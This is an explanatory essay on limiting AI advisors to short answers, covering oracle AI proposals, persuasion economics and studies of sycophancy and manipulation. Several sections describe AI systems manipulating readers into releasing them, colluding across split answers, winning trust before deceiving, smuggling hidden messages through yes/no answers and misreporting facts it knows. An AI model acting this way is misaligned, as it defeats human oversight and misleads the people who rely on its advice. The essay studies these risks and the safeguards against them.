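# How restricting the answer format of AI advisors changes their capacity to mislead

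## What an AI advisor is, and what restricting its answers means

An AI advisor is an AI system that affects the world only through the answers it gives to a decision maker, the person or institution that asks a question and acts on the reply. Its answer format is the set of answers it may give, such as yes or no, one item from a list, a number between 0 and 1, or free text. People mostly consult an advisor because it knows more than they do, so they often can't tell whether an answer is good just by reading it. Restricting the format is one proposed safeguard. AI safety researchers developed the proposal with superintelligent machines in mind, but anyone who asks a chatbot about a medicine also has to decide how much explanation to let it give.

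Suppose a hospital board must decide whether to adopt a new treatment that is expensive and has side effects. In trials, 1 in 100 patients died with the treatment, against 2 in 100 without it. The board consults an AI advisor that has processed every trial and all the hospital's own records. It could ask for only a yes or no, or for the probability that the treatment will lower deaths among its own patients next year. It could also commission a written report, or set up a debate in which two advisors argue for opposing answers before a judge.

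These formats differ enormously in how much information they can carry. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely answers, and a choice from a list of n answers carries at most log2(n) bits. A yes or no therefore carries at most one bit, a choice among eight treatments at most three, and a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 at most about 6.7. A page of 3,000 characters, each from a set of 32, can carry up to 15,000 bits. The number of bits doesn't measure importance, so the single bit in "adopt it" may matter more to patients than everything else on the page.

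An advisor misleads the board when it leaves the board with a less accurate belief or a worse decision, whether its statements are true or false. It manipulates the board when it chooses answers for their effect on the board rather than their accuracy. An advisor with bad data can mislead without manipulating, and manipulation can be harmless if the answer that pushes the board where the advisor wants happens to be correct. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instead count influence as manipulation when it deliberately gets round a person's capacity to reason. They contrast it with rational persuasion, which offers evidence that the person can scrutinise. That contrast is hard to apply to a one-word answer, since "yes" contains neither an appeal to fear nor any evidence.

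### From question to action

Between the board's uncertainty and the treatment of a patient lie five steps, and misleading can enter at each.

1. Someone words the question. "Does the treatment halve the risk of death?" and "Is the treatment worth its cost and side effects?" can have different true answers. The person who chooses between them may be a board member, a manager who already wants the treatment, or nobody at all, if the board asks the advisor to draft the question.
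2. Someone fixes the permitted answers. A list with only "adopt" and "reject" on it has no room for "try it on one ward for six months". Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, note that for an advisor confined to a list, the list itself partly defines the question.
3. The advisor picks an answer. It may pick a false one, or it may pick whichever of several acceptable answers best suits some purpose of its own.
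4. The decision maker interprets the answer. The board may take "yes" to mean "yes, for all our patients" when the evidence covers only those under 65.
5. The decision maker acts. What the board does also determines what anyone learns afterwards: if it rejects the treatment, no patient receives it and the advisor's "no" never meets a test. Armstrong and O'Rourke raise a related problem about rewarding an advisor for predicting whether a treatment will work. Somebody has to try the treatment, or the reward has nothing to track.

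A rule about answer format changes the second step, which narrows the choice at the third. It does not change the wording of the question, and it affects interpretation and action only indirectly, by giving the board less information.

The last two steps are worth separating, because experiments suggest that an advisor can change people's beliefs without changing their actions. In the health part of their study, Akbulut and colleagues had people compare two invented food supplements, one more effective and one with milder side effects. Some participants discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, and others turned over information cards that favoured one side. When the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, more people switched their preference than with the cards. But the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they gave up part of their bonus for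 a trial of the supplement or asked to consult a health advisor. The model did change what people did with their money in the study's investment task.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants rated AI advisors as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations to charity did not differ from those of people who had talked to a human or received no advice. How convincing an advisor seems is therefore a poor measure of its effect on decisions.

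### Error, flattery and strategy

An advisor can wrongly answer yes for different reasons, and the user sees the same answer in each case. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar example, in which a language model wrongly tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may lack the information and produce something plausible, which is an honest error. It may have the unfavourable evidence but agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may mislead the user strategically, because the false belief serves an objective such as keeping the user engaged.

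The remedy depends on the cause. Better information helps with honest error, and changing what training rewards should help with flattery. Neither does much about an advisor that has the right answer and a reason to withhold it. For that case, Shi and colleagues suggest constraining the system's objectives and finding ways to detect when its goals diverge from those its developers intended.

One method on their list, varying the incentives to see whether the answer changes, works even on a one-word answer. The board could ask its question in two separate sessions, noting in one that its members favour the treatment and in the other that they oppose it. If the answer changes, that is some evidence of flattery. The test is less useful for detecting strategic behaviour, because an advisor that recognised it could give the same answer both times.

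*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) measured how far a model's claims can differ from its own estimate of the truth. The researchers had language models act as shopping assistants for users who wanted a product with a particular feature, and controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest item. When Llama-3-8b knew that the item lacked the feature, it claimed the feature was present in 11.8 per cent of cases before training that rewarded user satisfaction, and in 67.9 per cent afterwards. When it had no information either way, the same training raised the rate of positive claims from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent.

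The researchers also estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. They concluded that the training had made the model uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than it had confused the model about what was true. Llama-3-8b is small and now old, so the percentages are no guide to current advisors. But the result does distinguish what a system has worked out from what it tells the user, which a wrong answer alone cannot do.

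### True statements that mislead

An advisor can also mislead the board without saying anything false. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) study paltering, the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression. It differs from lying because the statements are true, and from omission because the speaker does more than stay silent.

An advisor could easily sway the board by choosing how to describe the treatment's effect. It could report that the treatment cuts the risk of death by 50 per cent, that it cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, or that doctors must treat 100 patients to prevent one death. All three describe the same effect. *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation*, a protocol for a study of medical reviews, summarises research which found that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug when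 they see the first figure than when they see either of the others. Systematic reviews cited in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* similarly found that people perceive a larger benefit, and more often decide in favour of treatment, when they see relative figures such as the first.

The contrast can be much starker than in the hospital case. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* has an example from breast cancer screening, where "25 per cent lower risk of dying" and "one fewer death per thousand women" describe the same data.

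Checking each sentence for truth won't catch this, and existing tests of AI systems mostly miss it too. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks (standard test sets) for deception in language models. All of them test for fabrication, but only 18 per cent test for omission. Only three include true statements that mislead by framing or emphasis, and none makes them its main subject. The board would learn little from a good truthfulness score about whether its report was fairly written.

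### The oracle proposal

An oracle is an AI that is allowed only to answer questions, with the aim of making it safer. LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, a reference page on a forum where people discuss AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the idea at length. It starts from the concern that a superintelligent system could steer the future according to flawed goals, and that preventing this in general had proved harder than expected. An oracle narrows the problem because it can act only by answering.

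They still thought it potentially dangerous, though perhaps safer than an unrestricted AI. A capable oracle could exploit the psychological weaknesses of the people who read its answers, and confining the machine does not protect them from this.

Armstrong and O'Rourke express this worry in a small formal model. The oracle chooses one output from a set o1, o2, …, on, e. Most outputs end the episode, but e is a message that eventually leads its readers to release the oracle, which brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward and can work out what e does will choose e, whatever the question. The model assumes that such a message exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that nobody knows how easy it is to manipulate people through answers. They deliberately take the pessimistic case, reasoning that a design that works there will work in easier cases. They propose two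 repairs. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list that excludes e, and a counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued informally that an oracle would have goals. According to LessWrong's summary of his argument, a system must select correct beliefs from among a vast number of incorrect ones, and doing so is already pursuing a goal, which more computing power would help it achieve.

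Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, dispute that good prediction leads to goals. They propose a system that assigns probabilities to true-or-false statements, or declines to, and whose training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. They call a predictor "honest" if it is non-strategic and calibrated, meaning that events it gives a probability of x per cent happen x per cent of the time. Such a predictor can still be wrong. Their proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor depends on assumptions about how training behaves and how rare such predictors are, and it does not cover honest mistakes or human misuse. If the design works, the hospital board need not fear a scheming advisor, but the board could still ask the wrong question or misread the probability.

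No version of the proposal removes the advisor's influence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier statement of the same research programme, acknowledges that an oracle's answers affect the world because its users act on them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) states more bluntly that people consult an oracle to be influenced by its answers. A format that had no effect on the board would be safe but useless. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) adds a concern about access, since an oracle is a powerful resource for whoever can question it.

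### Two expectations about narrow formats

One might expect fewer permitted answers to leave less room for manipulation. In the formal model this is true by construction, because the oracle cannot send e once e is off the list. The expectation also applies to more everyday manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues searched their model's conversations about public policy for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, social pressure and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of responses when the model had instructions to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when it had only a hidden goal to pursue. None of these tactics fits in an answer of "yes" or "0.7". It is less clear how much influence would disappear with them, because the researchers also found that the frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict how likely the model was to change people's beliefs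 or behaviour.

The shopping experiment also supports this side, but only weakly. The multiple-choice question recovered a belief that the advisor no longer expressed in free text, but training had rewarded the conversation and not the multiple-choice reply. An advisor rewarded for pleasing people with its yes-or-no answers would have a reason to distort those answers instead.

The rival expectation is that restricting the answers moves the manipulation elsewhere. If the advisor may only say yes or no, whoever words the question or draws up the list has more power over the outcome. The board also loses the material it needs to check the answer. It could give a written report to the hospital's own pharmacologist, who might notice that the largest trial excluded elderly patients. A "yes" or "no" gives the pharmacologist nothing to examine, but it still decides whether patients get the treatment.

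People disagree partly because they picture different harms. Talking a guard into opening the door presumably takes a message of some length, so a short list of allowed answers makes it harder, but a single wrong word can lead to a bad decision about a treatment. For treatment decisions, the value of a wider format depends largely on whether the board can use the extra material. If nobody at the hospital can assess the report, its length gives the advisor more room to persuade without helping the board catch mistakes.

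## How much a sender can persuade with few messages

Limiting an advisor to fewer answers is expected to leave less room for manipulation, and economists can calculate the effect. They model a sender (the advisor) who has information and a receiver (the decision maker) who has to act on it. The two want different things, and the receiver knows this. Economists can then compare how often the sender gets its way with unlimited messages and with only two or three.

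### The prosecutor's two messages

The standard model is Bayesian persuasion, set out in Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). The sender commits to a rule for which message to send in each circumstance, and the receiver learns the rule. The rule then produces a message from the facts, and the sender can't alter or hide it after that. The receiver updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, and takes the action that looks best to her. The sender can therefore manipulate her only through the design of the rule.

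Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. Both he and the judge know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor's rule is his choice of investigation. He decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and he must by law report the full result.

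Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor does better with one that often fails to clear the innocent. Suppose there are 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. The investigation reports "guilty" for all 30 and for a random three in seven of the 70 innocent, another 30 people. It reports "innocent" for the remaining 40. Half of the 60 people reported "guilty" are guilty, so when the judge hears that report her belief is exactly 0.5, and she convicts. (The model assumes that she convicts when she is indifferent. If she might not, the prosecutor can mislabel slightly fewer innocent people and lose almost no convictions.) Convictions go from 0 to 60 per cent, even though the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

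The judge makes no error of reasoning. If the message were "50 per cent" instead of "guilty", it would be perfectly calibrated. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without any message. A receiver who knows the rule can always ignore the messages, so in this model advice never makes her worse off on average. The model therefore measures how far an advisor can steer decisions. The advice is harmful only compared with the better advice the same advisor could have given, which here would have spared 30 innocent people from conviction.

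The general method works with the beliefs that messages produce. Bayes' rule requires only that these beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the prior, which is the belief before any message. In the example, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some rule for sending messages can produce any set of beliefs with the right average, so the sender only has to find the set with the highest average payoff. On a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief, the payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upward. The highest average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that never falls below this graph. That curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the belief goes from 0 to 0.5, so its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

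The sender never needs more messages than the receiver has actions. If two messages lead to the same action, the sender can merge them without changing what the receiver does, so each message can be treated as a recommendation. A yes/no format therefore doesn't make this kind of sender less persuasive when the decision has two options. If the hospital board is choosing between "adopt" and "reject", an advisor that gains from adoption can secure it just as often with one bit as with a 15,000-bit page. A written report could also persuade through flattery or false urgency, but the model excludes these because its receiver responds only to evidence.

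### Fewer messages than actions

A short list starts to hurt the sender when the receiver has more than two options. Aybas and Turkel (2026), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, limit the sender to k messages, which means at most k different beliefs. The best the sender can achieve is

V(k) = the maximum of w1·u(q1) + … + wk·u(qk), subject to w1·q1 + … + wk·qk = p.

Here p is the prior, a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world. The q's are the beliefs that the messages produce, the w's are the probabilities of those messages, and u(q) is the sender's payoff when the receiver acts on belief q. The sender splits the prior into at most k beliefs that average back to it, choosing the split with the highest average payoff. Aybas and Turkel call this k-concavification, because with enough messages it gives the concave curve from the prosecutor's case.

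They also bound what one more message can add. If the sender's worst payoff counts as 0, then for any k of at least 2

V(k+1) − V(k) ≤ 2/(k−1) × V(k).

| Messages the sender has (k) | Most that one more can add, as a share of V(k) | Most that taking it away again can cost, as a share of V(k+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% |
| 11 | 20% | 17% |

The proof takes the best rule with k + 1 messages, arranges the messages in a circle and merges one neighbouring pair. Each message stays unmerged in k − 1 of the k + 1 possible choices of pair, so the merged rules keep, on average, at least (k − 1)/(k + 1) of the original payoff. The best rule with k messages must do at least as well as that average.

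Cutting a persuasive advisor's list of possible answers from twelve to eleven removes at most a sixth of its success, while cutting the list from three to two can remove up to two thirds. The loss can also be zero, as it is for the prosecutor, but losses from several cuts can add up. In one of Aybas and Turkel's illustrations, a sender that always succeeds with eight messages succeeds only one time in eight when limited to two.

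### Three treatments and a cautious doctor

Suppose a doctor is choosing among treatments A, B and C, exactly one of which is best for the patient. The prior probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The doctor prescribes a treatment only if she is at least 80 per cent sure it is the best one, and otherwise waits. An AI advisor knows which is best, but its reward depends only on whether she prescribes something.

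With two messages, the advisor can get the doctor to prescribe for at most 50 of 100 patients. If the messages were "A" and "B" and she followed both, she would prescribe for all 100, and at least 80 of the prescriptions would have to be right. But A or B is best for only 75 patients, so she must wait after one of the messages. The advisor does best to use the other message to recommend A, the treatment most likely to be right. It says "A" for the 40 patients who need A and for 10 of the other 60, drawn evenly from those who need B and those who need C. The message is then right for 40 of 50 patients, exactly 80 per cent, so the doctor prescribes. She waits for the other 50 because neither B nor C is best for 80 per cent of them. If the advisor recommended B instead of A, she would prescribe for only about 44 per cent of patients.

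With three messages it always succeeds, for example by telling the truth.

Aybas and Turkel's formula for this class of problems gives the same results. With k messages, the sender always succeeds if the probabilities of the k likeliest treatments add up to at least the doctor's threshold. Otherwise, the sender's success rate is the sum for the k − 1 likeliest treatments divided by the threshold. For two messages the sum is 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.8, so the success rate is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. For three messages the sum is 1, so the sender always succeeds. The result is sensitive to the threshold, since a doctor who acted at 0.75 would prescribe every time, even with two messages.

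In this example, the third message doubles the advisor's success rate, although the bound allows it to triple. The rate does triple with four treatments at 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 and a threshold of 0.9. The advisor then succeeds a third of the time with two messages and always succeeds with three.

The limit on messages hurts the advisor but doesn't necessarily help the doctor. Her threshold of 0.8 implies that a wrong prescription harms her four times as much as a right one benefits her. With two messages, she makes 40 right prescriptions and 10 wrong ones, which cancel out. With three, the advisor could be completely honest, and the doctor could make 100 right prescriptions. But the advisor earns the same reward from a three-message rule that is right only 80 per cent of the time, and the resulting 80 right and 20 wrong prescriptions also cancel out.

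Aybas and Turkel cite credit ratings as evidence that real senders fill a category right up to its threshold. Griffin and Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations (bundles of repackaged debt) issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the rating agency gave its top grade, AAA, to 75.5 per cent of each deal, while its own model supported that grade for 63.4 per cent. Among AAA portions issued before April 2007, 1.3 per cent met the agency's published default standard for that grade, and 92.5 per cent met only the standard for the grade below. The pattern fits the theory, but it can't show that investors understood what the label had come to mean, as the receiver in the theory would.

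### Many decisions at once

The doctor's advisor answered one question, but a real advisor may answer thousands. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) shows what a sender gains by linking many similar decisions. In its example, a firm wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. Investors gain 1 from a good project and lose 7 on a bad one, so they approve a project only if it has at least a 7/8 chance of being good. With a yes/no message for each project, the firm says "good" for every good project and one in seven bad ones. Investors then approve 4/7 of the projects, or 57 per cent.

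Now suppose the firm gets only one yes/no message for every two projects.

- It could talk about half the projects and stay silent on the rest. Investors then approve 2/7 of them, or 29 per cent.
- It could group the projects in pairs, and say "good" whenever both are good and in one sixth of the cases where only one is. It then says "good" for a third of the pairs (1/4 + 1/2 × 1/6). Each project in such a pair is good with probability 7/8, so investors approve both, and the rate rises to 33 per cent.
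- With ever larger batches and more elaborate rules, the approval rate approaches 51.9 per cent.

The last figure is about nine tenths of what the firm gets with twice as many messages.

Channel capacity, the largest number of bits a channel can carry reliably per use, sets this limit. The entropy H(x) = −x·log2(x) − (1−x)·log2(1−x) measures uncertainty in bits, where x is the probability that a project is good. A project with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is good with probability 7/8 has about 0.54. Averaged over all projects, the messages can reduce the investors' uncertainty by at most the capacity available per project, which here is half a bit. Le Treust and Tomala prove that no rule beats the limit and that a sender with enough decisions can get arbitrarily close to it. The decisions can differ, provided that each type comes up often.

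Random errors in the channel don't stop this either. If the channel flips one message in four, a single message can never make investors more than 75 per cent sure, and they always reject a lone project. But a firm with many projects and an equal number of noisy messages still gets about 30 per cent of its projects approved.

Restricting each answer therefore does little to restrict an advisor that gives many answers, since a thousand yes/no replies can carry up to 1,000 bits in total. However, the firm's advantage depends on knowing about every project before it sends its first message, and on investors who know the code and read the whole batch before they decide anything. A hospital would remove much of this advantage if it asked about one patient at a time and acted on each answer before asking the next question.

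### Commitment, updating and a shared prior

All these figures assume that the sender can commit to its rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this assumption strong but defend it with cases where it roughly holds. US law obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Schools fix their grading policies in advance, and major journals consider a medical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. The figures are still useful if the assumption fails, because no sender facing the same receiver can gain more without commitment than with it, so 60 per cent is an upper limit.

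An AI advisor comes closer to commitment than most human advisors in that its developer fixes the model before anyone asks it a question, so its way of answering already amounts to a rule. But the receiver also has to know the rule, and a board that has seen a few dozen answers knows it only roughly.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a case between full commitment and none, in which the sender sometimes gets to replace an official report with a message of its choice. In the paper's example, a country's leader has influence over the central bank, and a firm reading the bank's report can't tell whether it is the official one. A user who has read the results of a model's safety tests is in a similar position, not knowing whether the model behaves the same way outside the tests.

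The assumption about the receiver matters more for safety. Little (2023), an overview of formal work on persuasion, explains that these models assume the receiver understands the speaker's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule. The limit on persuasion depends on that assumption. If a judge believed whatever the investigation reported, the prosecutor could have it report "guilty" every time and get 100 per cent convictions with a single bit. A yes/no format therefore does not protect someone who takes the answer at face value.

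A receiver can also be rational but more cautious than the judge in the example. Robertson studies a judge who minds wrongful convictions more than wrongful acquittals, and finds that the prosecutor gains from persuasion even when this aversion is extreme, but only if he doesn't underestimate it. A judge who needs to be 90 per cent sure will convict at most a third of defendants (0.3/0.9), which is still more than the 30 per cent she would convict if the prosecutor were fully honest. But if he keeps the investigation he designed for a threshold of 0.5, she convicts nobody.

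He runs the same risk if he is wrong about the prior. Suppose the judge believes that only 20 per cent of defendants are guilty. Under the original rule, a report of "guilty" raises her belief to about 37 per cent, so she acquits. Aybas and Turkel cite recent work on senders who know neither the receiver's prior nor her preferences and choose the rule that limits their worst possible regret. An advisor that has learned a decision maker's beliefs and standards from past conversations can tailor its rule more precisely without needing extra answers.

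### When the sender cannot commit

Without commitment, the prosecutor's scheme fails because he would say "guilty" every time, and the judge, knowing this, would acquit everyone. Economists call this setting cheap talk, because the sender can say anything without penalty and is not bound by it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, notes that cheap talk always has an equilibrium in which the receiver learns nothing. (In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.) When the receiver has two possible actions and the sender prefers the same one whatever the facts, as the prosecutor does, the receiver learns nothing in any equilibrium. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) finds that, outside special cases, a sender that cares only about the receiver's action benefits from commitment exactly when the best rule it could commit to involves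 randomising, as the prosecutor's does when he mislabels three innocent people in seven.

Some information can get through if the interests of the two sides overlap. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, study a sender that knows a quantity on a scale and wants the receiver to act on a somewhat different number. They find that the sender in effect reports only which interval the quantity falls in. (Their original proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected, but the theorem is right.)

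Suppose an advisor knows the ideal dose of a drug, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and always wants the doctor to give 0.1 more than that. Under the usual assumption that the harm from a wrong dose grows with the square of the error, the advisor can credibly send at most two distinct messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The doctor responds with the midpoints, 0.15 and 0.65. If the ideal dose is exactly 0.3, the advisor wants the doctor to give 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by misreporting. Any finer division would give it a reason to exaggerate. If the advisor's bias falls to 0.01, up to seven intervals are possible. If the bias is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, so the doctor learns nothing.

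In that setting, limiting an advisor with a bias of 0.1 to two answers makes neither side worse off, because its incentives already kept it from conveying more than two distinct answers. Crawford and Sobel also find that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer. But Kamenica and Gentzkow find that when the sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, closer preferences can make it reveal less.

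Limits on messages can reduce persuasion more under cheap talk. In an appendix, Aybas and Turkel show that a sender that cares only about the receiver's action can then get no more than its payoff from the least favourable belief its messages produce. In the three-treatment example with two messages, "A" leads to a prescription and "wait" doesn't, so the advisor would say "A" for every patient. It would be right 40 per cent of the time, so the doctor would ignore it and its success rate would fall from a half to zero. With three messages the rate is still 100 per cent, because the advisor benefits equally from every recommendation and has no reason to lie about which treatment is best.

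A comparison can extract information that a direct question can't, even when both have one-bit answers. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller will always say yes if the buyer asks whether a good is worth having, but has no reason to lie if the buyer asks which good is better. Asking for the comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer also does better on average.

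But this honesty is fragile. If treatment A earned the advisor a slightly larger reward, it would prefer to say "A" whatever it knew, and the doctor could no longer rely on what it said. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) reports an earlier result that, in a class of models that includes ones like the seller's, no informative equilibrium survives if the receiver is even slightly unsure about the sender's preferences. In games with two states where the sender's preferences depend slightly on the facts, some equilibria also disappear, but the sender can still get its best payoff.

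### Limiting what the receiver can do

A receiver may do better to restrict her own actions than to restrict the sender's messages. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) begins with a professor who has written glowing letters for two students and won't say which is stronger. When the hiring committee says it can interview only one of them, he admits that one is a bit better. He wants both to get interviews, but if only one can, he prefers the stronger student.

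The same thing happens in the courtroom if the judge may convict at most 30 per cent of defendants and the prosecutor likes any conviction but prefers convicting the guilty. Under his old rule, he reports 60 of every 100 defendants as "guilty". The judge can convict only half of them, so on average she convicts 15 guilty people and 15 innocent ones. The prosecutor now does better by reporting "guilty" only for the 30 who are guilty. The judge then decides all 100 cases correctly instead of 70, although the prosecutor still uses the same two messages.

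Su and colleagues prove that with two possible states and two actions, a tighter limit never hurts the receiver if the sender's interests overlap with hers in this way and the limit would still let her act correctly if she knew the truth. A hospital could therefore benefit from having a fixed number of treatment places if its advisor gained more from treating patients who respond, but the limit would give an advisor that gained equally from every patient no such reason to be more honest. The guarantee doesn't extend to three states, for which they construct a case where the more constrained receiver is strictly worse off.

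## Yes/no answers and short lists

The economic models leave out the danger that safety researchers had most in mind, that a message could persuade its readers to release the machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle is meant to prevent this by having the machine choose its answer from a list, L, that is intended to contain no such message. In the extreme case L contains only "yes" and "no", and they think it highly unlikely that either word would lead anyone to release the oracle. For more open answers, they suggest estimating K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permitting only messages shorter than K.

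Nobody knows K, and an estimate that is too high lets the harmful message in. Even if no answer on the list is dangerous in itself, the choice between them can affect who holds power afterwards. *Contest*, a 2019 post by Armstrong, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. One commenter imagines that a hostile AI is about to emerge and that one option on the list would stop it. The oracle might recommend a different option so that the hostile AI wins and gives the oracle the highest possible reward.

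### Rewarding a pick from a list

The oracle picks an answer, people act on it, and they reward the oracle once they see what happened. For a list of company shares, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of items on the list and r(o) is the rank that the chosen item turns out to have. If a hospital used it for a list of eight treatments, picking the best one would earn 1, the third best 5/7 and the worst 0. (Some picks help to make themselves true, as when investors buy a share because the oracle named it.)

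To rank eight treatments, the hospital would have to try all eight. It would need to try only two under a method that Armstrong and O'Rourke propose for choosing research projects. The hospital would try the oracle's pick alongside one random alternative, and reward the oracle according to how much better its pick does. It could give each treatment to 500 patients. The result would be noisy. If 1 per cent of patients die on the better treatment and 2 per cent on the worse, the worse one will still do at least as well about one time in eight.

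The people comparing the two may use their own judgement, so they can ask for things they can't define in advance but would recognise. But a subjective score also rewards a pick that only looks good at the time of scoring.

The oracle must be trained to maximize only the reward for its current question. If it also pursued future rewards, it could answer honestly for months to win the board's trust and then use that trust to pass off one false answer. It could also give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. A short list of allowed answers can't prevent either strategy, because it limits the oracle's answers without changing its goal.

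### How short answers add up

Suppose the operators are confident that no message of up to 5 bits is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle picks from 32 messages that the operators consider safe, but together they can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 different messages, and the operators' confidence doesn't extend to those. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a set of messages L can be safe without the set of pairs L × L being safe.

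Ten bits is about two characters of text, which is hardly enough to persuade anyone of anything. But a ten-bit answer could still do harm if it selects something larger, such as one of 1,024 candidate drugs. "Group 17" and "number 4 in the group" are harmless as separate answers, but the drug they identify together may be a poison.

If nobody can check the first half of the answer without the second, both oracles are still waiting for their rewards when the operators read the whole message. Both gain more if that message gets them released than they could by answering correctly, so each has a reason to collude by supplying its half.

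The remedy is to check each part before asking for the next. If the hospital had grouped the drugs by the protein they act on, it could test in the laboratory whether blocking protein 17 helps. It would reward the first oracle, shut it down, and only then ask the second which drug to use. The first oracle would gain nothing from a dangerous message that someone completes later. The second oracle still chooses among 32 ways of completing the message, and one of them could be dangerous by coincidence, but a dangerous message is much less likely than when two oracles design their halves to fit.

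With enough questions, yes/no answers can spell out any text. A computer stores text as a string of 0s and 1s, so a user can ask about each bit in turn, starting with "Is the first bit 1?" The 3,000-character report from the hospital example would take 15,000 questions. A user could still extract instructions for something harmful this way, but more slowly.

An oracle working against its user has a harder task, because it would have to hide its message in answers to questions that the user chose for their own reasons. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, considers an oracle that answers only yes or no and that its operators reset after every answer. He concludes that the oracle might in principle be able to smuggle out a dangerous message, but that it is unclear whether it could in practice, partly because it would have to conceal that its answers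 were dishonest.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a 2010 forum post by Paul Christiano, proposes questioning a hostile AI one bit at a time as a safeguard. The user wants the AI to prove a theorem, but a valid proof could also contain a hidden threat or manipulation. So the AI gives its proof to an automatic filter, which tells the user only whether it received a valid proof that meets the user's condition. The filter always reports at a fixed time so that the AI can't signal by delaying.

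The user first asks for a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, with a fresh AI each time, until one succeeds. The user then works out the text one bit at a time. If the shortest proof were 1011, the user would learn that no proof of that length begins with 0, that one begins with 10, that none begins with 100, and so on. The whole process takes about two questions per bit. The user gets the shortest proof, or the first in alphabetical order if several are equally short, so the AI has no choice of wording.

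The filter can confirm only a "yes", because the AI has to hand over a proof to get one, whereas an AI that answers "no" may have found a proof and withheld it. To prevent this, Christiano relied on punishing every failure severely. Commenters objected that the AIs might coordinate without any contact, each predicting what the others would do. If all of them withheld the short proofs, the search would settle on a longer one with room for a message. Christiano first replied that no AI would accept punishment to benefit the others, but later added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all". Separating the AIs, or starting a fresh one for each question, therefore doesn't guarantee that their answers are independent.

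### Ten questions to a stronger model

An oracle limited to a few short phrases may be of little use. When the forum post *AI box question* suggested such a limit, one commenter replied that it isn't clear how anyone would save the world with access that restricted.

There is now some evidence on the more modest question of how much an honest advisor can pass on in a few bits. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, put ten yes/no questions to a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5 (both from late 2025). They wanted to compress text, partly so that data centres could limit outgoing data and make it harder to steal a model. Haiku first tried a problem in mathematics, science or programming, then wrote the questions about its own solution. Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution.

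The main measure was the share of Haiku's initial errors that it then corrected, counting only problems that Opus could solve. It ranged from 23 to 72 per cent on the easier tests, though the 72 per cent is based on only 12 problems, and from 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones.

Answering ten questions also gives Haiku more time to think, so in a control, Haiku answered its own questions. In another version, Opus both asked and answered the questions.

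| Test | Problems | Haiku asks, Haiku answers | Haiku asks, Opus answers | Opus asks, Opus answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% | 27.6% |
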